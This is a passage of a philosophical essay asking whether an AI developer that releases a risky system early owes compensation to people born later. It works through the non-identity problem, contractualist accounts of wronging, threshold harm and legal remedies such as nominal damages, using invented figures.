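| First | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| Second | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| Third | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom lives 20 years longer in the second outcome than in the first. On the Two-Tier View, this outweighs Dick's life in the first being 20 years longer than Harry's in the second, so the second is better. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second because of Harry, and the first is better than the third because of Dick. So on this view each outcome is worse than one of the others. The Wide Principle ranks them as equally good, which is much easier to believe. But Parfit's objection concerns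 how good outcomes are. It doesn't rule out stronger duties to people who already exist, and those duties are what matter for compensation.

### What it means to owe someone something

A directed duty is owed to a claimant, whom the agent would wrong by violating it (May 2015, *Directed Duties*). If the developer owes Ana $1,000, she can demand the money or waive the debt. Philosophers disagree about how central these powers are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the will theory holds that only those who can exercise a right can have it, so distant future people cannot have rights against people now alive. On the interest theory, a right need only protect some interest of its holder. The will theory makes it harder to show that Chidi has a right against the developer than that Ben does, since Ben could make demands of the developer once he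 grew up.

An impersonal duty is owed to no one, so no one can waive it, and in that respect it is stricter than a duty owed to a person. Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. They all consented and nobody exists later to complain, but Parfit thinks they would still have acted wrongly, because so many later people could have had good lives. Universal consent to a dangerous AI system could likewise remove Ana's claim but leave an impersonal objection to the risk.

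A directed duty also takes priority over other good uses of the same money. If the developer owes Ana $1,000, it cannot settle the debt by sending $1,000 to a malaria charity, even if the charity would do more good with it. *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* explains this priority by giving special weight to how much the duty's fulfilment matters to the person who is owed it.

*Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that when someone breaches a duty, the person who was owed it is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. The size of the payment depends on what the wrong did to her. Under beneficence, the part of morality concerned with doing good, the giver may instead choose the recipient, the amount and the form of help by asking where the money will do most good.

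The law professor Gregory Crespi, in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, reaches much the same conclusion as Schwartz about distant generations. He argues that if only the consequences for particular people matter, we do not "owe it to them" to make sacrifices, so such sacrifices are charity. Parfit's view is more demanding. It can require a government to protect later-born people whether or not voters feel generous, although the government still does not owe this protection to Ben.

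Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, thinks that this view leaves later-born people poorly protected. He argues that a duty to a particular person normally settles what one should do, rather than being one more consideration to weigh. If living people owe one another duties of this kind but have only impersonal duties concerning the future, then the living come first whenever the two conflict. Someone who opposed climate measures because they would eliminate jobs could defend putting present workers first in this way. Kumar finds that priority hard to accept, and takes it as a reason to think that we owe duties to later people themselves. He defends such duties with an account of how imposing a risk can wrong someone.

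His argument shows what is at stake if the impersonal view is correct, but it does not show that the view is false. Directed duties also do not always take priority over impersonal reasons. An engineer who has promised to repay a friend this afternoon should miss the appointment if she alone can stop a leak that would poison a valley for centuries, no matter who will live there. The possible end of humanity matters much more, so impersonal reasons could well be decisive in choosing whether to release an AI system.

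Kumar's point is more convincing when a fixed sum has to be divided. A company that cannot pay all its debts may not give its remaining money to charity. If Ana and everyone else alive in 2027 had claims that used up the AI windfall, Ben would get nothing, even if there were an impersonal reason to provide for him. Parfit himself finds it plausible that we should sometimes favour people who already exist. In his example, we can either save Jack, aged 70, who would then live one more year, or ensure that the next person born lives to 80 rather than 60. Parfit thinks the second outcome would be better, but that we may still be required to save Jack. He also warns that if every generation favoured existing people in this way, they might together "wreck the Earth".

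### Attempts to find a debt

Starting from the developer's gains avoids the need to identify a victim. Suppose that releasing the system in 2027 earned the developer $40 billion more than waiting until 2029 would have. If the release was wrong, it seems unjust to let the developer keep that money, whoever was hurt. Courts sometimes take wrongful gains without proof of loss. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the British government claim money that a publisher still owed George Blake, a former intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. Blake had published a memoir in breach of his undertaking to the intelligence service, and the government had shown no financial loss.

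But Blake had given that undertaking to the government, so it was clear who should receive the money. If the developer breached a duty that it owed to nobody, a state could still fine it $40 billion, but would then have to decide how to spend the fine. The reason for taking the money doesn't give Ben a stronger claim to it than a hospital has. The amount also doesn't depend on what happened to him, since the developer would have gained the same $40 billion if he had faced a tenth of the danger.

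The legal scholar Philip Peters tries instead to widen the idea of injury. His chapter in *Harming Future Persons*, a collection edited by Roberts and Wasserman (2009), describes a sperm bank in Florence that sold the sperm of a man with hepatitis C and genital herpes. Screening donors would not have spared any infected child the infection, because other donors' sperm would have produced different children. Peters argues that the sperm bank still caused an avoidable injury by failing to substitute a healthier child for one who would suffer. The children conceived through the sperm bank, as a class, suffer more than they needed to.

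This could justify a law that requires screening, though Peters notes that American courts have not yet decided whether such an interest is strong enough to limit reproductive freedom. By analogy, it could justify safety rules for AI developers, but it does not justify a payment to Ben. Peters reports in the encyclopedia entry *Future Generations, Reproductive Technologies and Obligations to* that supporters of the idea concede that an injured child should not receive damages unless her life is worse than never existing. The obstacle to paying Ben is that the class would have had different members if the developer had waited. His group does worse than that other group would have done, but he has lost nothing himself. The timing is not an obstacle, because Peters accepts that a duty can take effect once a person exists.

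Parfit's Wide Principle is about benefits to people, but it does not support compensating Ben. The early release gave Ben an existential benefit, and Parfit says that people who receive such benefits have reason to be grateful. The shortfall is the difference between what Ben received and what Bea would have received from the safer choice. But Bea never exists, and as Parfit writes, "we can't owe anything to people who never exist". Paying Ben the difference would improve his life, but it would not restore anything the release took from him.

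A legislature could give Ben a claim directly. Suppose that in 2030 a parliament taxes the developer to finance a fund that must by law pay everyone $5,000 when they turn 18. If officials refuse to pay Ben in 2050, they leave him $5,000 worse off than if they had paid, and his existence no longer depends on what they do. He can sue them, so even the will theory allows that he has a right. He need not have held this right in 2030. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice explains that present choices can affect rights that people will have only once they exist.

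Of these attempts, only the law gives Ben an enforceable claim, but that claim comes from the statute and not from the release. He would have the same claim if the parliament had raised the money from a tobacco tax and the developer had done nothing wrong. The parliament could also have chosen $50 or $50,000, or limited the payment to poor families, and if it had never passed the law, Ben would have had no complaint about the missing $5,000. Impersonal reasons may support setting up such a fund, but they do not show that the developer already owed Ben money when the parliament met.

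### How an impersonal planner would spend the money

An official might have $10 billion from the AI windfall to spend on 100 million later-born people like Ben. She could pay each of them $100, or she could fund safety work that lowers the yearly danger from 0.05% to 0.04%. Over eighty years, the safety work would reduce Ben's chance of dying in the catastrophe from about 3.92% to 3.15%. At $10 million for preventing one death, the figure Jones took from American agencies, that reduction is worth about $77,000 to each person. The safety work also makes it more likely that Chidi and those after him will be born. If the official cares only about how well later lives go, she will spend all the money on safety. The numbers are invented, but paying cash would be better only if safety work achieved far less than this.

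She reasons as Parfit does about the medical programmes, where the better one is whichever prevents more cases, no matter who benefits. If safety work stopped being worth its cost, she would still have no particular reason to pay the people who had lived with the danger. She would look for the people the money would help most, who might be ill or very poor and live where the system had never run, and she would put Ben last if he were rich.

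An impersonal view can give some weight to fairness. Larry Temkin counts fairness, equality and desert, as well as total well-being, among the things that make an outcome good. An official who agreed with him might think it better if those who bear a risk share in the profits from it, and so might set some money aside for Ben. But she would weigh this improvement against others, and would still spend the whole sum on safety if the gain in safety were large enough.

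By the same calculation, Ana's money would also go to the safety programme if the developer owed her nothing. If the developer does owe her $1,000, she may give it to the programme, and that might be wise, but the official may not make that choice for her. Ben may well prefer safety work to a $100 payment too, but on the impersonal view the official does not need his agreement.

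## The view that people can be wronged without being made worse off

On the impersonal view, Ben gets money only if giving it to him does the most good. To have a claim of his own, he must show that the developer wronged him. That claim conflicts with the rule that a developer owes compensation only to people it left worse off, and with Boonin's premise that an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody. Several philosophers reject both, because people often wrong others without leaving them worse off.

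Kumar describes a driver who races past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Nobody is hurt, but the driver has wronged both the parent and the child by exposing them to serious danger for no good reason.

James Woodward made a similar point about rights in a 1986 article, also called "The Non-Identity Problem". In one of his examples, an airline refuses to carry a man because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, yet the airline violated his right to equal treatment. Woodward argued that rights protect particular interests, so a gain to someone's life as a whole doesn't cancel a violation. On his view, people who bury nuclear waste carelessly wrong those it later poisons, even if the victims owe their existence to the policy. He compared this to knowingly making a promise one can't keep.

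The airline could have treated its passenger properly, but the developer could not have done anything in 2027 to give Ben a life without the danger. The comparison with promising is meant to address this difference, because someone who can't keep a promise can still decline to make it. But the comparison doesn't explain why Ben has a right against such danger, or how much danger would violate that right.

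### Scanlon's contractualism

T. M. Scanlon offers a way to answer both questions in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject". No actual agreement is needed. To test a principle for a certain kind of situation, one considers each affected person's objections to it and compares them with the objections to alternative principles. The right principle is the one whose strongest objection is weakest.

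Each objection has to come from a single person's point of view. *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who lies badly injured in the electrical room of a television station during the World Cup final. Helping him means interrupting the match for millions of viewers. Their disappointments do not add up to outweigh his pain, because no single viewer has as strong an objection as he does. Similarly, a developer could not justify a grave danger to some people by adding up small conveniences to a billion users.

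Scanlon thinks people have reason to follow such rules because they want to live with others on terms they could justify to those others. Building on this, Kumar argues that one person wrongs another by ignoring what she owes him as someone entitled to a justification. Whether she also harms him does not affect whether she has wronged him, though Kumar allows that it may affect what she owes him in redress.

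### How a choice can endanger people not yet conceived

Kumar uses this account to argue that choosing Parfit's Risky Policy wrongs the people who will live much later. He reasons that a rule will cover countless situations, and nobody can know in advance who will be in them, so objections to it come from what Scanlon calls standpoints. These are the reasons that people in a certain position typically have, such as wanting to avoid bodily injury. Kumar adds that people could hardly get on with their lives if they first had to learn the particular tastes and weaknesses of everyone they might affect.

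People must judge a rule before they know how things will turn out, so the strength of an objection to it depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to someone in the objector's position, whoever she is.

Suppose that in the invented case the early release makes goods only slightly cheaper for living people and earns the developer an extra $40 billion. Someone like Ben, who has a 3.9% chance of dying in the catastrophe, then has a much stronger objection to the release than anyone has to waiting. The answer is much less clear if the system would cure most fatal diseases. People who are already gravely ill would then have a strong objection to waiting, because many of them would die before the safer release. The Risky Policy gives living people only a somewhat higher standard of living, so Kumar's verdict on it may not apply to every hasty release of an AI system.

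Kumar next has to explain how a policy can endanger people who would not exist without it. He argues that risk depends on what the person choosing could know. For example, a man's risk of going bald before fifty is the proportion of men like him who do. Kumar also imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child, who turns out not to carry the dangerous mutations. Kumar thinks they were lucky but still put their child at risk. Similarly, the Risky Policy puts people at risk under the general description "people who will live in the distant future". Anyone who later fits that description can say that the policy endangered her.

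One might object that putting someone at risk means making her danger greater than it would otherwise have been. The proportion of men who go bald shows how likely baldness is, but not whether anyone's choice made it more likely for a particular man. Ben's 3.9% likewise doesn't show that the developer's choice increased his danger, and he would have faced no smaller danger under the safer release. But Kumar's argument doesn't require an increase in danger, only that the developer exposed people like Ben to a danger it could not justify to them.

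Ben has his entitlement because he lives with the system, and many other people could have fitted that description. Kumar still insists that the developer wrongs Ben himself, not an abstract standpoint. Similarly, a restaurant that carelessly serves spoiled food wrongs the customers who eat it, even though its staff did not know who would come in that evening.

### If nobody comes to fit the description

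Kumar concedes in a footnote that if no one who fits the description ever exists, the choice was still wrong but wronged no one.

The number of people wronged is a poor measure of how badly things turned out. Suppose the 2027 system kills everyone in its first year. The developer has wronged Ana and everyone else alive, but not Ben and Chidi, because they never exist. If the catastrophe comes in 2100, the developer has wronged Ben but not Chidi. If the system runs for centuries without an accident, the developer has wronged Ana, Ben, Chidi and many people after them.

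Contractualist views of extinction also give little weight to lives that never begin. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) names Scanlon as the most notable philosopher who gives merely possible people no weight in moral decisions. Finneron-Burns accepts that human extinction might be bad, but denies that it would be unjust, because there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. She would still let living people reject a rule requiring everyone to be sterilised, since they have reason to want control over their bodies and the chance to have children. Living people could likewise object to an AI system that might kill them all. But on this view, the fact that possible future people such as Chidi might never be born adds nothing to the case against it.

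### Concern for whoever will exist

Caspar Hare defends a related idea in "Voices From Another World" (2007). He holds that the relevant comparison for how a person fares is sometimes how whoever would have been in her position would have fared, rather than how she herself would have. Philosophers call this *de dicto* concern, meaning concern for whoever fits a description, as opposed to *de re* concern for a particular individual.

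Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, retells Hare's main example. Tess, a road safety officer, makes people wear seat belts, and a year later injuries in accidents are less severe. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing. Most of last year's victims would have had no accident if they hadn't spent a few seconds fastening their belts, so Tess made things worse for them. Hare replies that her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be, and that she succeeded.

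Boonin objects that Tess does her job well because she reduces the injuries that victims suffer. She would not do it well by redirecting accidents towards healthier people, even though the victims would then be in better health afterwards. Wilma's choice is more like redirecting accidents, because if she had waited, a healthier child would have been born instead of Pebbles, and Pebbles would not have been spared anything.

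Räsänen answers with the case of a water inspector who can't stop a contamination but can choose which district it reaches. Sending the water to a wealthy district would lower some residents' health from 100 to 90, while sending it to a poor district would lower some residents' health from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks she should send it to the wealthy district, although the loss is greater there, because the victims would still end up healthier. On his account, how well off people end up can matter more than how much they lose. But everyone in both districts already exists, and ordinary concern for people who are worse off explains his verdict equally well. The case doesn't show that a parent wrongs one child because another child would have been healthier.

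A regulator who delayed a dangerous AI system would help the people of 2050 in the same sense that Tess helps accident victims. That is a good reason for the delay but a weaker basis for paying Ben, who could never have had Bea's safer life. Kumar notes that his argument resembles Hare's but does not rely on comparing better and worse lives.

### Whether the actual person has a complaint

In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, a response to Kumar's earlier work, Katz agrees that contractualists can show that a choice like Wilma's is wrong, but questions whether they can also show that she wrongs Pebbles. A drunk driver who passes Bill on a quiet road breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject, and wrongs Bill by endangering him. If Bill had stayed at home, the driver would still have acted wrongly but would not have wronged him. Katz thinks Wilma's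 case may be closer to the one in which Bill stays at home, because Pebbles did not yet exist to be endangered when Wilma made her choice, which instead raised the chance that her child would be blind.

Katz's main objection is that once Pebbles exists, Wilma has to justify herself to Pebbles and not to "future children" in general, because the point of contractualism is to live on justifiable terms with actual people. Pebbles has reason to object to being blind, but she can also count her love of Mozart and her relationship with her mother in favour of what Wilma did. Katz adds that even if existing isn't a benefit, people have some reason to affirm the past events on which the things they value depend, a point taken from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace.

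Rivka Weinberg, who also defends the contractualist answer, thinks Pebbles should not count her existence in Wilma's favour, since never existing would not have been bad for Pebbles. She says Pebbles should hold the blindness against Wilma without crediting Wilma with the good things in life. Katz finds this arbitrary, because Wilma caused the blindness only by causing Pebbles to exist. If Pebbles can blame Wilma for the bad parts of her life, it is hard to see why she can't also credit Wilma with the good parts.

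Katz thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether Pebbles has a complaint, and so warns that contractualism gives at best "an unstable grounding" for duties of compensation.

Finneron-Burns agrees with Kumar that people like Pebbles can have a complaint, but argues that existence should not be weighed at all. She reasons that nobody occupies the standpoint of someone who never exists, and that existing is a condition for having interests, not an interest itself. She adds that if people could reject a rule because it would prevent their existence, every rule could be rejected. For example, going for a walk can change who is born, so the people who would be born if walking were allowed could reject a ban, and those who would be born under a ban could reject permission to walk.

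The example of the walks shows that people who never exist should not have a veto. But Pebbles does exist, and Katz only allows her to count her life as a point in Wilma's favour, which would not paralyse anyone as a veto would.

Finneron-Burns also argues that Pebbles could have a complaint even if her existence did count as a benefit, because the test is whether someone *could* reasonably reject a rule, even if she *would* not. For example, a slave owner who profits from slavery could still reject it as unfair. Katz replies that a person must weigh all the reasons before rejecting anything. A surgeon who cuts open an unconscious patient gives him some reason to object, but she has not wronged him if the operation saves his life.

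Her more convincing reply starts from the chooser's reasons. People who use up resources do so for their own gain, without knowing which individuals will be born as a result, so they can't justify their choice by pointing to those individuals' lives. Selfish motives alone wouldn't rule out such a justification. A surgeon who cares only about her fee can still point to the patient she saved, because the patient needed that operation to survive. In 2027, however, the developer could expect that people would be born in 2031 and have good lives whichever system it released, so the prospect of those lives gave it no reason to prefer the more dangerous one.

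The dispute is therefore about when the justification has to hold. Kumar thinks later people should judge the choice by how the choosers could have expected it to affect people in general. That seems right for blame, which responds to how the developer made its decision. It is less clearly right for compensation, because a court setting a payment also considers how the act affected the claimant, and Ben's life is one of the act's effects.

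### Would Ben waive the right?

Parfit raised another difficulty for such claims in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined that his mother had knowingly conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life, when she could have waited and had a different child. If someone told him that she had acted wrongly by giving him a right that could not be fulfilled, he would reply, "I would waive this right". The developer may seem free to go ahead if it can foresee that Ben would also waive his right.

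Kumar grants that people who are glad to be alive cannot wholly regret a choice that their lives depended on, but he denies that this makes the choice permissible. Their lack of regret reflects their own position in hindsight, while they blame the choosers for how they treated the interests of future people at the time. He accepts that this blame is less personal than usual, because the choosers disregarded future people in general rather than anyone in particular.

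Elizabeth Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) holds that creating someone can harm her even if it does not make her worse off. In a 2009 article on the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", Harman considers parents who could treat their baby's deafness. If they don't, they may come to love the deaf person he grows into, and reasonably be glad that they left him as he was. But they have no such attachment yet, and their later gladness is not a good reason to refuse the treatment now. Ben's gladness that the developer released its system early would be similar, since it would come from attachment to a life that had not begun when the developer decided.

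Hallie Liberto's "The Exploitation Solution to the Non-Identity Problem" (2014) suggests a different reply. A worker with no other offers may gladly accept a tenth of the normal wage and promise never to complain, but her employer may still be exploiting her. Someone who would waive a right only because the alternative was never to exist might be in a similar position. This explanation fits the case of Kavka's slave child well, because the couple profit from creating him. It fits Ben's case less well, because the developer's profit comes from the early release and would have been the same if Ben had never been conceived.

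Parfit's reason for waiving the right does not apply to a claim for money. By the time Ben is old enough to waive anything, his existence is secure, so he would lose nothing by insisting on payment. He could be grateful for the 2027 release and still claim compensation from the developer. Even if he waived his own claim, he could not waive anyone else's.

### What could repair the wrong

Even if the developer wronged Ben, ordinary damages would be zero, because Ben is no worse off than he would otherwise have been.

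An apology is the cheapest remedy, and it suits a wrong that lies in disregarding people. A sincere apology usually includes the wish to have acted differently, which here seems to mean wishing that Ben had never been born. But Ben blames the developer for treating later people's safety as unimportant, so it can avoid this problem by apologising for how it made the decision. Ben might still reasonably find the apology hollow if the developer kept the whole $40 billion.

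Courts also award nominal damages, a token sum for the violation of a right that caused no proven loss. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the United States Supreme Court held that two pupils whom Chicago schools had suspended without a proper hearing could each recover no more than one dollar if the suspensions turned out to be justified. A dollar for each of the roughly 132 million people born in a year would cost the developer $132 million, a small fraction of what it gained. Ben would have to base his claim on a right, as the pupils did, because an ordinary negligence claim fails without proof of actual damage.

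A larger payment would have to put a price on the danger itself. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, suggests that an act can be bad for a child, and so harm it, without being worse for the child than the alternative. Ben could say that a 3.9% chance of dying in a catastrophe is bad for him in this way. Jones uses the American figure of $10 million for each death prevented, which would value that danger at about $390,000. But that is what it would be worth to Ben to have the same life without the danger, and no choice open to the developer in 2027 would have given him that life. Paying that sum to everyone born in a single year would also take more than $50 trillion, over a thousand times the developer's gain.

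Courts have another way to set damages for a wrong that causes no loss. In *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974), a company built houses in breach of a covenant that protected a neighbouring estate. The estate lost no value, but an English judge awarded its owner £2,500, or 5% of the company's expected profit, as the price the owner might reasonably have charged for permission to build.

This method is hard to apply to Ben. If he could have bargained for himself before the release, he would have had no leverage, because refusing would have led to the safer release and he would never have been born. Someone bargaining for whoever would live with the system could have refused, since the people she represented would then have been safer, and she could have asked for a large part of the $40 billion. Ben can collect that amount only if, as Kumar holds, his claim depends on his fitting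 the description "whoever would live with the system" and not on what the release did for him in particular.

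## The view that future people have a right to a minimum

Ben would have an easier case if everyone were entitled to a certain minimum, such as enough food or a reasonable degree of safety. If the 2027 release leaves him with less than that, he can say he is worse off than he ought to be, whatever would have happened under the safer release. This is threshold harm, which means causing someone to be below a minimum they ought to have.

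### Meyer's conditions for harm

Lukas Meyer's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice sets out four possible conditions for harm, each proposed as necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for an act to count as harming someone.

- Before-and-after condition: the act leaves the person worse off than she was before it.
- Comparative condition: the act leaves her worse off than she would have been if the agent had not acted towards her at all.
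- Threshold condition: the act causes her to be below the minimum, or to come into existence below it. She would not have been below it if the agent had not acted towards her at all. And if the agent could not avoid causing some such harm, he did not keep it as small as he could.
- Disjunctive condition: the act meets either the comparative condition or the threshold condition.

Ana meets the before-and-after condition if the system does not benefit her, because the release gives her a 3.4% chance of dying in the catastrophe, a risk she did not face in 2026. Ben has no earlier state to compare with his present one.

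Under the comparative condition, Meyer's baseline for Ana is a world in which the developer releases nothing, not one in which it waits until 2029. She is worse off than in that world unless the system's benefits to her outweigh the danger. Ben does not meet the condition, because he would not exist in that world.

The threshold condition could apply to both Ana and Ben. If the minimum is a decent income and medical care, and they have these, the developer has harmed neither. If it includes a limit on the danger that other people may impose on them, both may be below it. It doesn't matter that Ben would not otherwise have existed, since someone who doesn't exist isn't below any minimum. The developer could also have reduced the harm by waiting.

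Meyer favours the disjunctive condition over a purely comparative one. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* defends a similar view, on which a person suffers harm if she is either worse off or badly off. Ana can then rely on a comparison or on the minimum, while Ben can rely only on the minimum.

Competition between developers creates a difficulty if a rival would have released an equally dangerous system in 2027 anyway. Ana would then have been in the same danger whatever this developer did, so the developer has not harmed her under any condition that depends on what would have happened without its release. But the rival's release would have led to different conceptions, so Ben would not have existed, and the developer can still count as harming him. It is hard to believe that Ben has a claim and Ana has none. The poisoned traveller in the desert raises the same problem for comparative harm,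 so both accounts probably need a better way to handle harms that someone else would have caused.

### Harm without a comparison

Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that harm and benefit are not opposite ends of one scale. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* retells her best-known example, in which a man called Wealthy can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. A brick breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who would otherwise have received no gold. Unlucky may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still seek damages for his arm.

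A rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him from the water does not owe him damages. According to Shiffrin, this is because the rescuer prevented a greater harm, while Wealthy only provided a benefit. One may burn an unconscious man's arm to save his face from burning, but not to make him extraordinarily handsome. Being born also provides a benefit without preventing a harm, because nobody is in a bad state before conception. So on Shiffrin's view, the good things in Ben's life do not cancel a harm that came with it.

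She accepts that, by this reasoning, almost all parents may be liable for burdens they impose on their children, and she thinks this helps explain why the law makes parents pay child support. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that some readers will be more confident that this conclusion is false than that her premises are true. Her reasoning is also harder to apply to Ben, because Unlucky had an unbroken arm before the brick fell, whereas Ben never had a safer life. The example therefore shows that a benefit need not cancel a harm, but it does not show that Ben's danger is a harm.

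Harman lists pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity as harms. If harm must involve comparison, she proposes comparing a person's condition with a healthy bodily state and a normal lifespan. Her main case resembles Parfit's Risky Policy. A lax policy on radioactive waste saves living people some inconvenience but gives later people burns and early cancers. Harman thinks the good things in their lives cannot justify their illnesses, because the people born under the stricter policy would have had similar benefits without similar harms.

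Another of her cases, like Woodward's airline example, involves someone who would have existed anyway. A man learns things in a Nazi concentration camp that make his life better overall, but the Nazis still wrongfully harmed him.

Harman allows people to cause harm by creating someone when the alternative is tragic enough. If people would die without a medicine that the 2027 system could have found, their deaths might qualify, so early release is not always wrong on her view. But the release's uncertain effect on population may count against the developer. Harman argues in *Harming as Causing Harm* that some acts are wrong because nobody knows whether they will result in more people or fewer.

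Danger is not on Harman's list, however. If Ben lives safely to ninety, the system has caused him no pain, injury or early death.

Simon Caney's account of human rights is more useful to him. In *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds*, Caney treats these rights as minimum standards and rejects pushing anyone below them to increase the total good. On his account, other people must not arbitrarily kill a person, create serious threats to her health or deprive her of the means of subsistence. The right concerning health covers threats as well as illness, so exposing someone to a serious threat might violate it even if she never falls ill. Caney also criticises cost-benefit analysis because it multiplies the size of a loss by its probability regardless of whether the people who create a risk also bear it.

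On his account, violating these rights creates a duty to compensate, but offering compensation does not make the violation acceptable. Giving a man a million dollars does not justify breaking his arms. A developer therefore could not justify endangering people by promising them a share of its profits.

### Rights of people who do not exist yet

The philosopher Richard De George objected that future generations do not exist now, so they cannot have anything now, including rights. Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, replies with an example from Joel Feinberg. A man hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to explode in six years. It kills and maims five-year-olds who had not been conceived when he planted it. He has plainly violated their rights, although they had none when he acted and he did not know who they would be. Likewise, the developer can violate the rights Ben has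 later even if Ben had none in 2027.

But unlike the children, who would have existed without the bomb, Ben would not have existed without the release. Davidson finds it hard to see how anyone can violate a right that no one could have respected.

The article *Wrongful Life* answers that someone violates a child's right by knowingly and avoidably putting her in a situation where she cannot enjoy that right, including by bringing her into existence in that situation. As in Woodward's comparison with promising, the developer can fulfil its duty by not creating a right that it cannot satisfy.

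This answer explains the duty but not the amount of compensation, since ordinary damages would still be zero. On the threshold view, the amount is instead whatever would bring Ben up to the minimum.

Davidson thinks that no solution to the non-identity problem is satisfactory yet. He argues that governments should still treat climate damage as a wrongful harm to later people, because anyone who would exclude a group from the ordinary rules about risk has to justify doing so. That is a good argument for safety rules, but a weaker one for making a company pay Ben, because the company might turn out to owe him nothing.

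### Where to set the minimum

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires giving priority to people who do not have enough. The version Meyer discusses combines two theses. The positive thesis is that there are weighty reasons to make sure people have enough. The shift thesis is that once someone has enough, the reasons to benefit them further change in weight. For example, if $10,000 a year is enough, raising someone's income from $8,000 to $10,000 may matter far more than raising it from $10,000 to $12,000.

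Some sufficientarians go further and say that justice gives no reason to provide the second $2,000. Critics have attacked this claim, and the shift thesis does not require it. Meyer also thinks that, between generations, people below the minimum should have priority, but not absolutely. If their priority were absolute, a tiny gain for one person below the minimum would outweigh any loss to people above it.

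The minimum can be based on basic needs, meaning things such as food without which anyone would suffer serious damage, whatever their nationality or religion. It can also be based on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities begins with being able to live a life of normal length, so a capability standard can take more account of safety than an income standard can.

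The minimum could instead depend on how well off other people are. If it is close to the average among a person's contemporaries, a policy that made everyone in 2100 equally miserable would leave nobody below it. If it is the level the present generation enjoys, a poor generation owes its successors little. Caring only about equality between generations also implies that it is in one way worse if later people are better off than earlier people. Meyer therefore thinks comparisons can help set a minimum but should not determine it alone.

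Berkey (2016), in *Human Rights, Harm, and Climate Change Mitigation*, argues that no minimum is both high enough to explain people's duties to the future and low enough to be believable. He imagines a climate version of Depletion, in which high emissions eventually leave people just above a basic minimum, while lower emissions would give different people extremely good lives. A low minimum gives no reason to choose lower emissions.

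Suppose, then, that the minimum is the living standard of a typical middle-class person in a fairly rich country. Berkey describes a possible child, Joe, whose life would be well worth living but just below that standard. The only alternative is to have no child. On this view Joe would have a complaint about having been born, which Berkey finds deeply implausible.

Berkey argues against the view that Joe has a complaint only if his parents could have had a better-off child, Jane, instead. He says the complaint would then depend on Jane, making it an impersonal reason presented as a right. He makes the same criticism of Harman, who discusses two women, Tammy and Patty, much like Parfit's Clare and Sarah. Tammy could have waited and had a hearing child instead of a deaf one, while any child Patty conceives will be deaf. Harman says that both women harm their children equally but that Tammy's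 choice is worse. Berkey thinks only the hearing child Tammy could have had explains the difference.

Harman replies that harm alone rarely makes an act wrong, because wrongness also depends on whether anything justified the harm. This is reasonable, but Berkey is still right that part of the explanation of why the act is wrong concerns a different child.

Claims to compensation may not need that part of the explanation, because people sometimes owe money for harm they were justified in causing. In another of Feinberg's examples, a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. She does nothing wrong, but she should pay the owner. Ben's claim could likewise rest on his own condition, without reference to the safer life Bea would have had. By the same reasoning, however, a developer that had no safer option would owe Ben as much as one that could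 have waited. Meyer's requirement that the agent failed to keep the harm small would avoid this result, but it makes the alternatives relevant again.

### A rich person in constant danger

If AI makes later generations rich, a minimum based on welfare will give most of them no claim. Suppose that in 2060 Ben earns $200,000 a year in today's money and has excellent medical care. He is far above even a generous welfare minimum, say $40,000 a year and good medical care. Someone the new wealth never reached might be below it, but she would be just as poor if the AI system were perfectly safe.

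A security minimum would limit the danger that others may impose. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that members of the public should not have to tolerate a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity carried on for society's benefit. Ben's yearly danger of 0.05% is 1 in 2,000, which is five times that limit. His result therefore depends on which minimum applies:

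| Minimum | Ben's position in 2060 | Is he below it? |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a year and good medical care | $200,000 and excellent care | No |
| Danger no greater than his contemporaries face | The same danger as everyone else | No |
| Danger no greater than people faced in 2027 | 0.05% a year, against 1% in 2027 | No |
| Imposed danger of no more than 0.01% a year | 0.05% a year | Yes |

Standards based on equality do not protect Ben because the catastrophe would kill everyone. A developer could make the system more dangerous without making him less safe than his contemporaries. A security minimum therefore has to be a fixed limit.

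It is still unclear whether someone can lack security while nothing bad happens to him. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that physical security is a basic right, because people cannot fully enjoy any other right if someone can credibly threaten them with violence. His *Last Opportunities* (2015) argues that the human rights of future people create urgent duties now. Catriona McKinnon holds that creating a means of extinction can undermine security even if extinction never happens. But Shue's reason for valuing security does not fully apply to Ben, because the developer is not using the danger to control him. Ben may have to rely on the simpler claim that nobody should have to live with such a high risk of being killed imposed on them.

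### What payment could restore

At Jones's figure of $10 million for each death prevented, a 0.05% yearly risk of death is valued at $5,000. If the developer pays Ben that amount every year, his income rises to $205,000 and his chance of dying stays the same. The payment puts him further above the welfare minimum but leaves him just as far below the security minimum.

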